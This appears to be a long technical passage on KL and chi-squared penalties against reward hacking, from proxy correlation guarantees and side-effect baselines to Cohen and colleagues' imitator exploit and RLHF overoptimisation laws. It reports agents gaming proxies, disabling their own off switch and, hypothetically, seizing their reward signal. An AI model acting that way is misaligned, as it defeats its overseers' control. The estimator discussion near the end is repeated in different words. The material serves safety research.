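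Todorov's linear equation has a Rényi version too. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, replaced relative entropy with other members of the family and kept the Bellman equation linear. They put the passive dynamics first in the divergence and scale it differently, so their α = −1 corresponds to a penalty of ½ ln(1 + χ²). With z(x) = exp(−2v(x)) and state cost q(x), the equation becomes

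z(x) = exp(−2q(x)) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′).

This keeps Todorov's fast method but loses the stronger protection against rare extremes. To keep the equation linear, Dvijotham and Todorov also had to change how the agent evaluates the future. At α = −1 the agent minimises −ln E[exp(−v)], where v is the cost-to-go, instead of the average of v. This gives extra weight to the best outcomes, and they describe it as risk-seeking. For a given cost-to-go, the two changes cancel, and the best policy is still the passive dynamics reweighted by exp(−v) and rescaled. In a single choice with a gain of 20 on a one-in-a-million event, this agent brings the event about in 99.8% of runs, just as an agent with the ordinary relative-entropy penalty would at β = 1.

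### Correlated proxies

A χ² penalty gives a guarantee about the true reward if the designers know how well the proxy tracks it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. It defines reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the base policy does.

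One of their test environments is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The designers want short commutes and use average speed as a proxy, which works well for normal driving. An agent that optimises average speed learns to block the on-ramps with its cars. Traffic on the motorway then flows freely, but the drivers stuck on the ramps never finish their commutes.

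To derive the guarantee, rescale the proxy reward R̃ and the true reward R so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. The difference R̃ − rR then has a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a new policy π can raise the average of this difference by at most √((1−r²)χ²), where χ² compares the occupancy measures of the two policies. Rearranging gives

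E_π[R] ≥ (1/r) ( E_π[R̃] − √((1−r²) χ²) ).

Suppose r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25. If the proxy rises by 0.45 standard deviations, the true reward must rise by at least 0.19. If the proxy rises by only 0.2, the lower limit is −0.125, so the true reward may have fallen.

The guarantee is positive only if the proxy gain exceeds √(1−r²) times √χ². The largest gain any policy could make with the same departure is √χ². The agent must therefore achieve more than 60% of that maximum when r = 0.8, and more than about 95% when r = 0.3. A weakly correlated proxy leaves very little room for changes that don't raise the proxy directly.

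### Why penalties on actions misjudge outcomes

The usual penalty in training compares the agent's action probabilities with the base policy's and averages the result over time. In one glucose environment, a controller gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. One policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step. Its action probabilities stay close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

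Small departures accumulate here, as they did for the walker with the slightly biased coin, so limiting the average departure per step does not limit how far the glucose distribution can move. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to guarantee a minimum improvement in true reward. Occupancy measures include glucose levels, so a penalty on occupancy grows when the patient's condition changes.

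Occupancy is harder to measure than action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the agent's states and actions from those of the base policy. Their algorithm, ORPO, uses the discriminator's output to estimate the ratio between the two occupancy measures, then calculates the penalty from that ratio.

The experiments compared penalties in five environments, including the traffic and glucose ones. In the third, a pandemic simulator, the agent sets lockdown rules and the proxy leaves out their political cost. The fourth trains a language model on a small reward model, with a larger one standing in for the true reward. In the fifth, a grid, a robot waters tomatoes but also scores well by standing in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty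 weight for each method. Higher is better, and the occupancy columns cover states and actions together.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | Actions, KL | Actions, χ² | Occupancy, KL | Occupancy, χ² | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
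| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse that occurred without one. The advantage of penalising occupancy rather than actions is clearest for glucose, where action penalties did no better than the base policy, while the χ² occupancy penalty closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. The same penalty closed only 11% of the gap in the pandemic simulator. In the tomato grid it did better than training on the true reward, so the true-reward column is not a strict upper limit.

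The evidence for χ² over relative entropy is weaker. For the language model, χ² scored 16.94 and relative entropy scored 16.81, with a standard deviation of 0.27 across the relative-entropy runs. When Laidlaw and colleagues measured occupancy over states alone, relative entropy scored slightly higher than χ² in the pandemic simulator, and χ² scored −2.18 in traffic, worse than either action penalty. Whether the penalty compares actions or occupancy seems to matter more than which divergence it uses.

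The language model has no separate occupancy results because it wrote a single reply to each prompt, which makes the two kinds of penalty equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the penalties to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

The comparison also used the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have, both to choose the best penalty weight and to calculate r. But the χ² penalties worked over a wider range of weights than the relative-entropy penalties, which should make a rough guess at the weight less dangerous.

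### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent directly against the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. With both rewards rescaled as before, they find that this worst case gives the agent an average of exactly

r g − √(1−r²) √(χ² − g²),

where g is the agent's average proxy reward. Part of χ² comes from the change that raises the proxy, and the adversary cannot turn that part against the agent without breaking the correlation. Subtracting g² removes it.

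In the example with r = 0.8 and χ² = 0.25, the newer formula guarantees a true gain of 0.23 for a proxy gain of 0.45, while the older one guarantees 0.19. For every r, both formulas guarantee a positive true gain only above the same proxy gain, which is 0.3 in this example. The newer formula therefore guarantees a larger improvement but doesn't extend the guarantee to any more policies.

Liu and colleagues also found that ORPO's discriminator received too few updates, so it underestimated some ratios, and the agent visited states and actions that the base policy never visited. Training the discriminator more thoroughly improved ORPO's worst-case results. The max-min agent did better still on worst-case reward and remained competitive on true reward. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, Liu and colleagues sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlation levels. The max-min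 agent had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of these levels.

The worst-case comparison favours the max-min agent because it measures what that agent was trained to maximise. It also leaves out runs that reach states and actions the base policy never visits, although Liu and colleagues report how often this happens. The agent could do the most harm in those runs, because the correlation sets no limit on the true reward for those states and actions. Designers must still choose r. Liu and colleagues searched for the value that gave the best worst-case result, and chose values from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

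A second version is for cases where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. The adversary's weights then show which features the agent is most likely to exploit. In tests, this version did best when the designers had listed the right features, and its advantage shrank when the true reward depended on a feature they had left out.

Caps on the ratio or on χ² limit useful discoveries as tightly as disasters, so they are most useful when the base policy is already capable. If the base policy solves a problem once in a million attempts, a 1% quantilizer solves it at most once in 10,000. An agent with the same order-2 divergence as the quantilizer, 4.6 nats, can solve it in 1% of attempts, and one with a relative-entropy budget of 4.6 nats can solve it in 38%. If the base policy solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, the quantilizer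 can solve it every time.

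## Choosing the reference, from passive dynamics to learned base policies

Each of these limits depends on the reference. If the default policy causes a disaster half the time, an agent that follows it receives no penalty. The penalty protects against a disaster only if the reference makes that disaster rare. Each of the usual choices of reference fails to do this in some situations.

### Random motion and physical drift

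Todorov used a random walk as the passive dynamics for finding paths through networks, where no route did any harm. In other settings, a random default can give a useful action and a disastrous one the same probability. Suppose an agent types eight-character commands on a keyboard with 30 keys, and the default presses keys at random. Every command then has a default probability of 1 in 30⁸, so a policy that always types one particular command has a relative entropy of 27.2 nats from the default. A limit on relative entropy that lets the agent type the command to back up a disk therefore also lets it type the command to erase the disk.

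Using random motion as the reference can even favour harm, because there are usually more ways to break something than to make it. If a robot arm moving at random would knock over a vase once in a hundred runs and arrange flowers in it once in a billion, ensuring that it knocks over the vase takes 4.6 nats of relative entropy, while ensuring that it arranges the flowers takes 20.7.

Physical drift is a poor reference when the system tends towards a bad outcome without control. Suppose a boat without power has a 99% chance of drifting onto rocks. Letting it drift adds no penalty, while guaranteeing that it misses the rocks adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats. With a budget of one nat, the agent can save the boat in at most 36% of runs.

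### Doing nothing

Inaction is hard to define, though it looks like a safer default. Researchers met this problem when studying side effects, the unwanted changes an agent makes while pursuing its task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares agents penalised when the world differs from a baseline state. Its main penalties measure lost options instead of relative entropy. Relative reachability, for example, is the average reduction in the agent's ability to reach other states. The choice of baseline raises the same difficulties for both kinds of penalty.

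The simplest baseline is the starting state. In a small simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer, who eats it. Eating is irreversible, so an agent penalised for any irreversible change from that state has a reason to take the sushi off the belt. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is this interference, agents scored 0.8 without a penalty and 0 with the relative reachability penalty.

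Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted removes this incentive, since the customer would have eaten anyway. But it can also lead the agent to undo its own work, a problem called offsetting. In a second simulation, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase that a belt is carrying to destruction. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase is safe. Several versions of the penalty led the agent to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Those agents scored 0, while agents with no penalty scored 0.98. In another test, agents penalised only for losing options relative to this baseline disabled their own off switch.

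The stepwise inaction baseline is instead the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the agent has no reason to put it back. This baseline avoided both interference and offsetting in the simulations. But it misses delayed harm, because a vase just placed on the belt is still intact, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare forecasts from the current state and the baseline state, with the agent inactive in both.

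Neither kind of inaction is a suitable reference for an agent that must keep acting. If the agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the agent would then incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) adds that starting the comparison earlier does not help if the agent takes over a moving car.

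Offsetting is sometimes desirable too. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline with forecasts, the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not cancel that penalty. They conclude that designers need a baseline that discourages the agent from undoing its task but lets it clean up after itself, and that nobody has found one.

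The relative entropy of a whole run works like the stepwise baseline because, by the chain rule, it compares each step with the default from the agent's current state. An agent that rescues the vase therefore has no reason to return it to the belt, but it also gets no credit for closing the door. Delayed harm also goes unpenalised. If lighting a fuse and lighting a candle are equally probable under the default policy, they add the same penalty, and the explosion adds nothing because it follows without further action. An occupancy penalty is closer to the older inaction baseline. It compares where the agent spends its time with where it would have spent it under the default policy, so it could reward offsetting.

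Using inaction as the reference creates a further difficulty. If the reference never acts, any action has infinite relative entropy, so a designer must give the reference some chance of acting. Suppose it does nothing 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random among 100 actions. Each action then uses 9.2 nats, so a budget of 100 nats allows about ten of them. The budget limits how often the agent acts but doesn't affect which actions it picks.

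Lindner and colleagues also describe chaotic environments, where the smallest action eventually changes details such as the weather. A penalty on the resulting state then discourages every action, and a penalty small enough to let the agent work may also permit serious harm. Penalising only the relative entropy of actions avoids this problem by ignoring consequences, so an ordinary change in the weather and a hurricane incur the same penalty if they follow from equally probable actions.

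### What people have done

Using human behaviour as the reference avoids the worst failures of using inaction. A human driver follows the road, which Krakovna and colleagues suggest as a better baseline for the car, though they note that such baselines are hard to define for tasks in general. Records of what people do supply a baseline without anyone having to define it.

Records of human behaviour also include harmful actions. If one driver in 50 in the records speeds past a school, an agent can do so every time with a relative entropy of 3.9 nats per pass. Selecting trustworthy drivers helps, but the records still cover only the situations those drivers met. An agent that can send a million messages an hour may face choices that no person in the records had.

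A designer also never knows exactly how likely a person is to take each action, so the reference is usually a model trained to predict human behaviour. Errors in that model become errors in the limit it places on the optimised policy.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show that an agent can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the person it imitates. Suppose a trusted clerk never gives out a customer's password, while an imitator of the clerk does so in one conversation in 1,000 and otherwise behaves identically. The clerk's relative entropy from the imitator is −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats, so the imitator predicts the clerk almost perfectly. An agent that copies the imitator exactly incurs no penalty for departing from it, but the agent's relative entropy from the clerk is infinite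 because it sometimes gives out a password, which the clerk never does.

Cohen and colleagues prove this with the same kind of two-outcome example. The agent's relative entropy from the clerk can be infinite even when the clerk and the agent each have arbitrarily small relative entropy from the imitator. With a budget of one nat, the agent in the example could give out passwords in 22% of conversations.

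The direction of the relative entropy explains the gap. Training an imitator to predict a person minimises KL(person||imitator), which is an average over what the person does, so giving a little probability to acts the person never does hardly affects it. The agent's penalty is KL(agent||imitator), which is an average over what the agent does, and the agent can concentrate on the acts that the person never does but the imitator gives a little probability.

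More data closes the gap slowly. By Laplace's rule of succession, an imitator that has seen n conversations without a leaked password assigns probability 1/(n+2) to a leak in the next one. Making a leak certain then takes 13.8 nats of relative entropy after a million conversations and 20.7 after a billion. This improvement can disappear in situations that have never arisen before.

### Simple behaviour after an unprecedented event

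The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator that predicts the person's actions by Solomonoff induction. The imitator considers every program that could be generating those actions. A program n bits long gets a prior weight of 2^(−n), so shorter programs start with more weight, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as actions come in. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of all the programs' predictions.

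Let U be the agent's utility function, and let E be an event that has never happened before and that a program can recognise, such as the arrival of a particular date. The argument shows that, once E happens, a policy with nearly the highest possible utility has only a limited relative entropy from the imitator:

1. Take any program that the imitator considers. Build a second program that behaves identically until E happens, then searches for a policy with nearly maximal utility and follows it.
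2. The additions take at most Δ more bits, where Δ covers a description of U, a description of E, a number that sets the target for the search, and a constant d for the search code.
3. The second program's prior weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first.
4. Until E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so the training data cannot change the ratio of their weights.
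5. Every program has a partner of this kind, so the partners together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
6. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it.

The log ratio between the two is then at most Δ bits on every sequence, so the relative entropy is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. If Δ is 100 bits, a budget of 69.3 nats is enough. The printed bound is Δ divided by log 2, which matches the proof if the logarithm is base 2, since log 2 is then one. With natural logarithms the bound is 1.44Δ nats, which still holds but is about twice as large as the proof requires.

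Stricter divergences do not remove the problem, because the proof limits the ratio on every sequence. A cap on the largest ratio, such as a quantilizer's, also allows the near-optimal policy once the cap reaches Δ bits. A smaller cap still restricts the agent more than a relative-entropy budget of the same size does.

The target in step 2 is the product of the desired utility and the probability of the history so far, and an exact description of that product could be very long. Cohen and colleagues note that slightly adjusting the desired utility can make the product simple. Even if the history has a probability of 2^(−1,000,000), a rounded number within 1% of the ideal target takes only about 40 bits to describe, most of them for the exponent.

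The agent can also save its budget until E happens, because following the imitator exactly incurs no penalty. Suppose Δ is 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, and the agent writes ten million tokens over its lifetime. The switch then adds an average of 0.00007 nats per token, which is far too little to notice when checking the average.

The length of the training record does not appear in the bound. It matters only because, as the record grows, more of the simple events have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. One reason is that round numbers have short descriptions. After a year of recording one action per second (31.5 million actions), the agent can wait for action number 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million). They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting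 new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that near-optimal behaviour fits within a modest budget, but showing that such behaviour is harmful takes a further argument. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent acting in the real world could get the most reward by seizing control of the reward signal and stopping people from interfering. If so, a safe budget must be smaller than the relative entropy of that plan.

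Solomonoff induction also cannot be computed exactly, and nobody knows what Δ would be for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues defend Solomonoff induction as a model of extremely careful, open-minded prediction, which future systems may approach. This is a reason to worry about better imitators, but it doesn't tell designers today what budget would be safe.

Switching to total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability instead of averaging log ratios, would make matters worse. Under a cap of 1%, the agent can take its favourite action 1% of the time even if the trusted person never would. Relative entropy at least rules out any action to which the reference gives zero probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent under a cap on total variation distance makes only the actions with the highest expected utility more likely, even when the reference copies the person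 perfectly.

### A teacher that falls silent

To test whether any of this applies to real models, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. The base policy was Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, which also played the student. After each student reply, a separate model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. A conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

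They first tried a fixed penalty per nat but could not find a good value. Once the agent found a strategy with a high reward, the reward far outweighed the penalty. A penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. They then built a network that enforces a relative-entropy budget for the whole conversation, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats. They kept three runs at each budget after discarding a fourth 10-nat run in which the agent had learned much less.

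The agents learned to say nothing, because the student tends to stay silent when the teacher does, and the scoring model rates an empty reply as neutral, which earns 0.5. Most of the relative entropy came from the first few empty turns. After that, the base model gave continued silence a high probability, so staying silent added little. The agents with 20 nats also switched from double to single line spacing, which let them fit more rewards into each transcript. For the other agents, 10 nats was not enough to force silence throughout, and they managed it only part of the time.

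GPT-3.5-turbo judged pairs of transcripts against each other. The table gives the share of comparisons won by the agent named first, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% (±4.1) | 29.0% (±5.1) |
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% (±3.6) | 4.0% (±2.2) |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% (±4.3) | 14.3% (±4.0) |

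Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversations without changing the budgets, which halved the average relative entropy per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. A lower average per token therefore did not mean more normal behaviour, and they advise developers to watch the total relative entropy.

They suspect that the agents moved further from human behaviour than from the base model. For constant silence to be only 10 nats from real human conversations, about one in 22,000 of those conversations would have to be like that. They find it implausible that so many teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you." This is a guess about the training data, because nobody measured the relative entropy from real teachers.

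The experiment supports part of the theory, since an agent used a small budget to move an imitator into a simple pattern, which the imitator then continued. But silence was simple for reasons other than being optimal, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, so the experiment does not test the claim that near-optimal policies have short descriptions. Language models also tend to continue any repeated pattern, which could explain the result without Solomonoff induction. Either way, a budget of 10 nats was too large to keep this teacher useful.

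In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter compared the paper's result to adversarial examples, where a tiny change to an image makes a classifier fail. The commenter suggested checking that text looks normal at several scales, such as in a summary as well as token by token. The relative entropy of a summary can never exceed that of the full text when both are measured against the same base model, so this check would tighten the limit only if the summaries had their own, separately learned reference.

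### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a remedy from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), an imitator that underestimates the probabilities of the person's actions. The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These minimum probabilities add up to less than one if the models disagree, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

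Suppose an office assistant can reply to a message, forward it or delete it, and has three models of its employer:

| Model | Weight | Reply | Forward | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the models and deletes the message 9% of the time. The cautious imitator keeps a model only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all more likely models. With α = 0.2, it keeps A and B, replies 50% of the time, forwards 30% of the time, asks 20% of the time, and never deletes on its own initiative. With α = 0.05, it also keeps C and asks 60% of the time.

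Lowering α makes the imitator safer because it is then less likely to discard the correct model. If α is less than δ times the correct model's prior weight, the correct model stays in the set for ever with probability at least 1 − δ. The imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. Every log ratio measured from the imitator is therefore at least as large as the one measured from the person, so

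KL(agent||person) ≤ KL(agent||cautious imitator).

A budget measured from this imitator is therefore also valid when measured from the person. If the person would never do something, the agent cannot do it within any finite budget. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The agent must also be free to ask for help. In the example with α = 0.2, an agent that always chose its own action would incur a penalty of at least ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, at that step alone. If the models disagreed completely, every action would exceed any budget.

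Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that an imitator's requests for help become rarer, in the sense that the cubed probability of asking has a finite sum over all time. This guarantee is fairly weak, since it would allow about 6,600 requests in the first million steps. Their imitator did better in a simulated travel agency, where it chose restaurants for three fussy clients using 531,441 possible models of the employee it imitated. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

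That simulation was small enough for Cohen and colleagues to compare every model. Nobody knows how to do the same for a large language model, so they could not test their proposal on one. They suggest that training several models and looking for disagreement might be a start. But they are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong reason to think the models cover all the important possibilities. Models trained on the same data may well miss the same possibilities. The conference version, *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), presents the same problem and proposed solution.

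Even a perfect version would have the person's limits. One LessWrong commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another replied that if a designer can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, they should also be able to extrapolate normal behaviour there, but conceded that normal does not imply safe. The first commenter thought rewards extrapolate further, since a person can recognise a cure for malaria without being able to carry out the steps to produce one. This seems right for goals that people can check. But tasks that people can check and cannot do themselves are also those where a high score is most likely to come from an unfamiliar plan, which the penalty is meant to prevent. Cohen and colleagues accept the trade-off and aim for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

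### Caution about anything new

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop the penalty for departing from human behaviour and make the agent wary of novelty instead. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that rewards as low as −L are possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore expects to have much more to lose than to gain from an unfamiliar plan. If even its best plan has a predicted value of −1 or less, it hands control to a trusted mentor. With L = 100, it does so if its best plan has a 2% chance of getting −100 for ever, even if the plan otherwise gets the maximum reward of 1, since 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02.

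The agent also hands over to a mentor at random, with a probability that falls to 1% by the millionth step, so that it can learn strategies it would not have risked trying. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that its own reward-seeking policy never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has.

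Short descriptions let an agent exploit the Bayesian imitator after an unprecedented event, but here they make the agent stop. This doesn't protect against harm that takes a long program to recognise, and a simple event that would be new and beneficial also has to wait for a mentor. Like the Bayesian imitator, the ideal agent can't be computed exactly, and it is safe only if its mentors are safe.

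## Relative-entropy penalties in language-model training

Language-model training is the largest practical test of the penalty. Developers train a network to predict text, fine-tune it on example answers, and then apply reinforcement learning. The reference π0 is the model from before the reinforcement learning stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model r(x,y), which scores answer y to prompt x. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers y to y′ is 1/(1 + exp(r(x,y′) − r(x,y))), so people prefer the answer with a one-point lead 73% of the time.

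The trained model π then maximises

E[ r(x,y) ] − β E[ KL( π(·|x) || π0(·|x) ) ],

where the second average is over prompts. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) gives the usual reasons for the penalty, which are to stabilise training, keep the text fluent and reduce reward hacking.

Developers have sometimes adjusted β during training. Nathan Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* describes how Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, who first applied this method to language models in 2019, set a target relative entropy and used a controller to adjust β. When the measured value exceeded the target, β rose by up to 2% per update, so doubling it took at least 35 updates. Most developers now use a small fixed β or no penalty.

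### Estimating the penalty from token probabilities

There are too many possible answers to sum over, so developers estimate the relative entropy from answers that the model writes during training. Lambert's *Regularization* gives the standard code. For each answer, the code adds up the log ratios of each token's probability under π to its probability under π0. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 under π and 0.25, 0.6 and 0.9 under π0, the sum is 0.693 + 0.288 + 0 = 0.98 nats. The sum for a single answer can be negative, but the average over many answers approaches the relative entropy.

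The estimate is noisy when the two models are close. In 2020 John Schulman, a co-author of the training algorithm PPO, compared the estimators k1 = −ln ρ, k2 = ½(ln ρ)² and k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ = π0/π for the sampled token. The average of ρ − 1 under π is zero, so k3 has the same average as k1, but k3 is never negative. The table applies all three to the coins used earlier, with a fair coin as the reference.

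| Estimator | 55% coin: average (standard deviation) | 90% coin: average (standard deviation) | What it penalises if differentiated directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.0050 (0.0998) | 0.368 (0.66) | Nothing, on average |
| k2 | 0.0050 (0.0005) | 0.285 (0.34) | KL(π\|\|π0) |
| k3 | 0.0050 (0.0007) | 0.368 (0.67) | KL(π0\|\|π) |

Training code usually estimates the relative entropy between the policy and its default from samples. "Approximating KL Divergence" compares three estimators, where r is the default's probability of a sample divided by the policy's: k1 = −log r, k2 = (log r)²/2 and k3 = r − 1 − log r. Suppose the default is a fair coin, the policy is a biased coin, and samples come from the policy. If the policy lands heads 55% of the time, the standard deviation of k3 is about 150 times smaller than that of k1. If it lands heads 90% of the time, k3 and k1 have about the same standard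 deviation, and k2 averages 0.29 nats when the true value is 0.37.

The last column matters when developers put the estimator in the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Differentiating the loss then treats the sampled tokens as fixed, although changing π changes which tokens the model samples. With samples drawn from the current π, the average gradient of k1 is Σ π ∇ln π = ∇ Σ π, which is zero because probabilities sum to one. The average gradient of k3 is the gradient of KL(π0||π), the relative entropy in the opposite direction.

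The two directions of KL divergence penalise new behaviour very differently. If training raises the probability of a behaviour from one in a million to 50%, KL(π||π0) is 6.2 nats but KL(π0||π) is 0.69. Two training methods with the same β can therefore restrict unusual new behaviour to very different degrees if they penalise different directions.

### The penalty as Bayesian updating

The optimum π* is again the tilted distribution, and the Bayesian reading of Todorov's problem carries over to language models. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, take π0 as the prior over texts and exp(r/β) as the likelihood, which makes π* the posterior. For each prompt, the training objective equals

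β ln Z(x) − β KL( π || π* ),

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) under π0. Training cannot change Z, so maximising the objective means bringing π as close as possible to the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) describes the result as the original model, updated to account for the reward.

On this reading, a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds over another by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likens a β near zero to treating the evidence as absolute truth, while a large β makes the update modest.

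The equivalence holds exactly at the optimum, but training usually stops short of it. The equivalence also doesn't guarantee that the reward, which serves as the evidence, is accurate. If β = 0.1 and the reward model overrates an answer by one point, the error multiplies that answer's odds at the optimum by about 22,000. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the equivalence for an agent's whole trajectory, although the agent can't directly change the probabilities of the parts that a website or a user supplies.

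### How true reward rises and falls

Using human labels to measure true reward at every stage of training is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward and used them to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, holding back a tenth for testing. They then optimised language models against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold reward.

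Write d for the square root of the relative entropy from the starting model, and set the starting model's average reward to zero. The curves that fitted the gold reward R were

- best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b ln d)

where a and b are positive and depend on the method and the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at four times the peak's relative entropy. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's relative entropy.

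Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then tested its predictions against new results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula has less support near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

Independent noise in the proxy would slow the rise but not cause a fall, at least if the errors are Gaussian, as in the earlier example. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which is true of typical answers but not of extremely long ones.

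Proxy reward models gave higher gold rewards when they were larger or trained on more comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, they did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more relative entropy than best-of-n to reach similar results, so a limit on relative entropy chosen for one method may not suit the other.

Adding a relative-entropy penalty to the reward let the model reach a higher proxy reward at a given relative entropy, but the gold reward at that relative entropy stayed the same. Like early stopping, the penalty only determined where training ended on the curve of gold reward against relative entropy. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

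Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a similar result with newer models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers without reasoning first, and used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. Reward hacking with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 was similar to that with no penalty. This makes it less likely that the earlier result was specific to one set-up, although both studies used a model in place of human judges.

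*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found a curve of similar shape for methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. When quality was measured by win rates judged by GPT-4, the reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for answer length did not remove over-optimisation.

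### How many nats the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how large a budget a given set of comparisons justifies. In their model, true rewards are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, they prove that the average gain is at most

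σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ).

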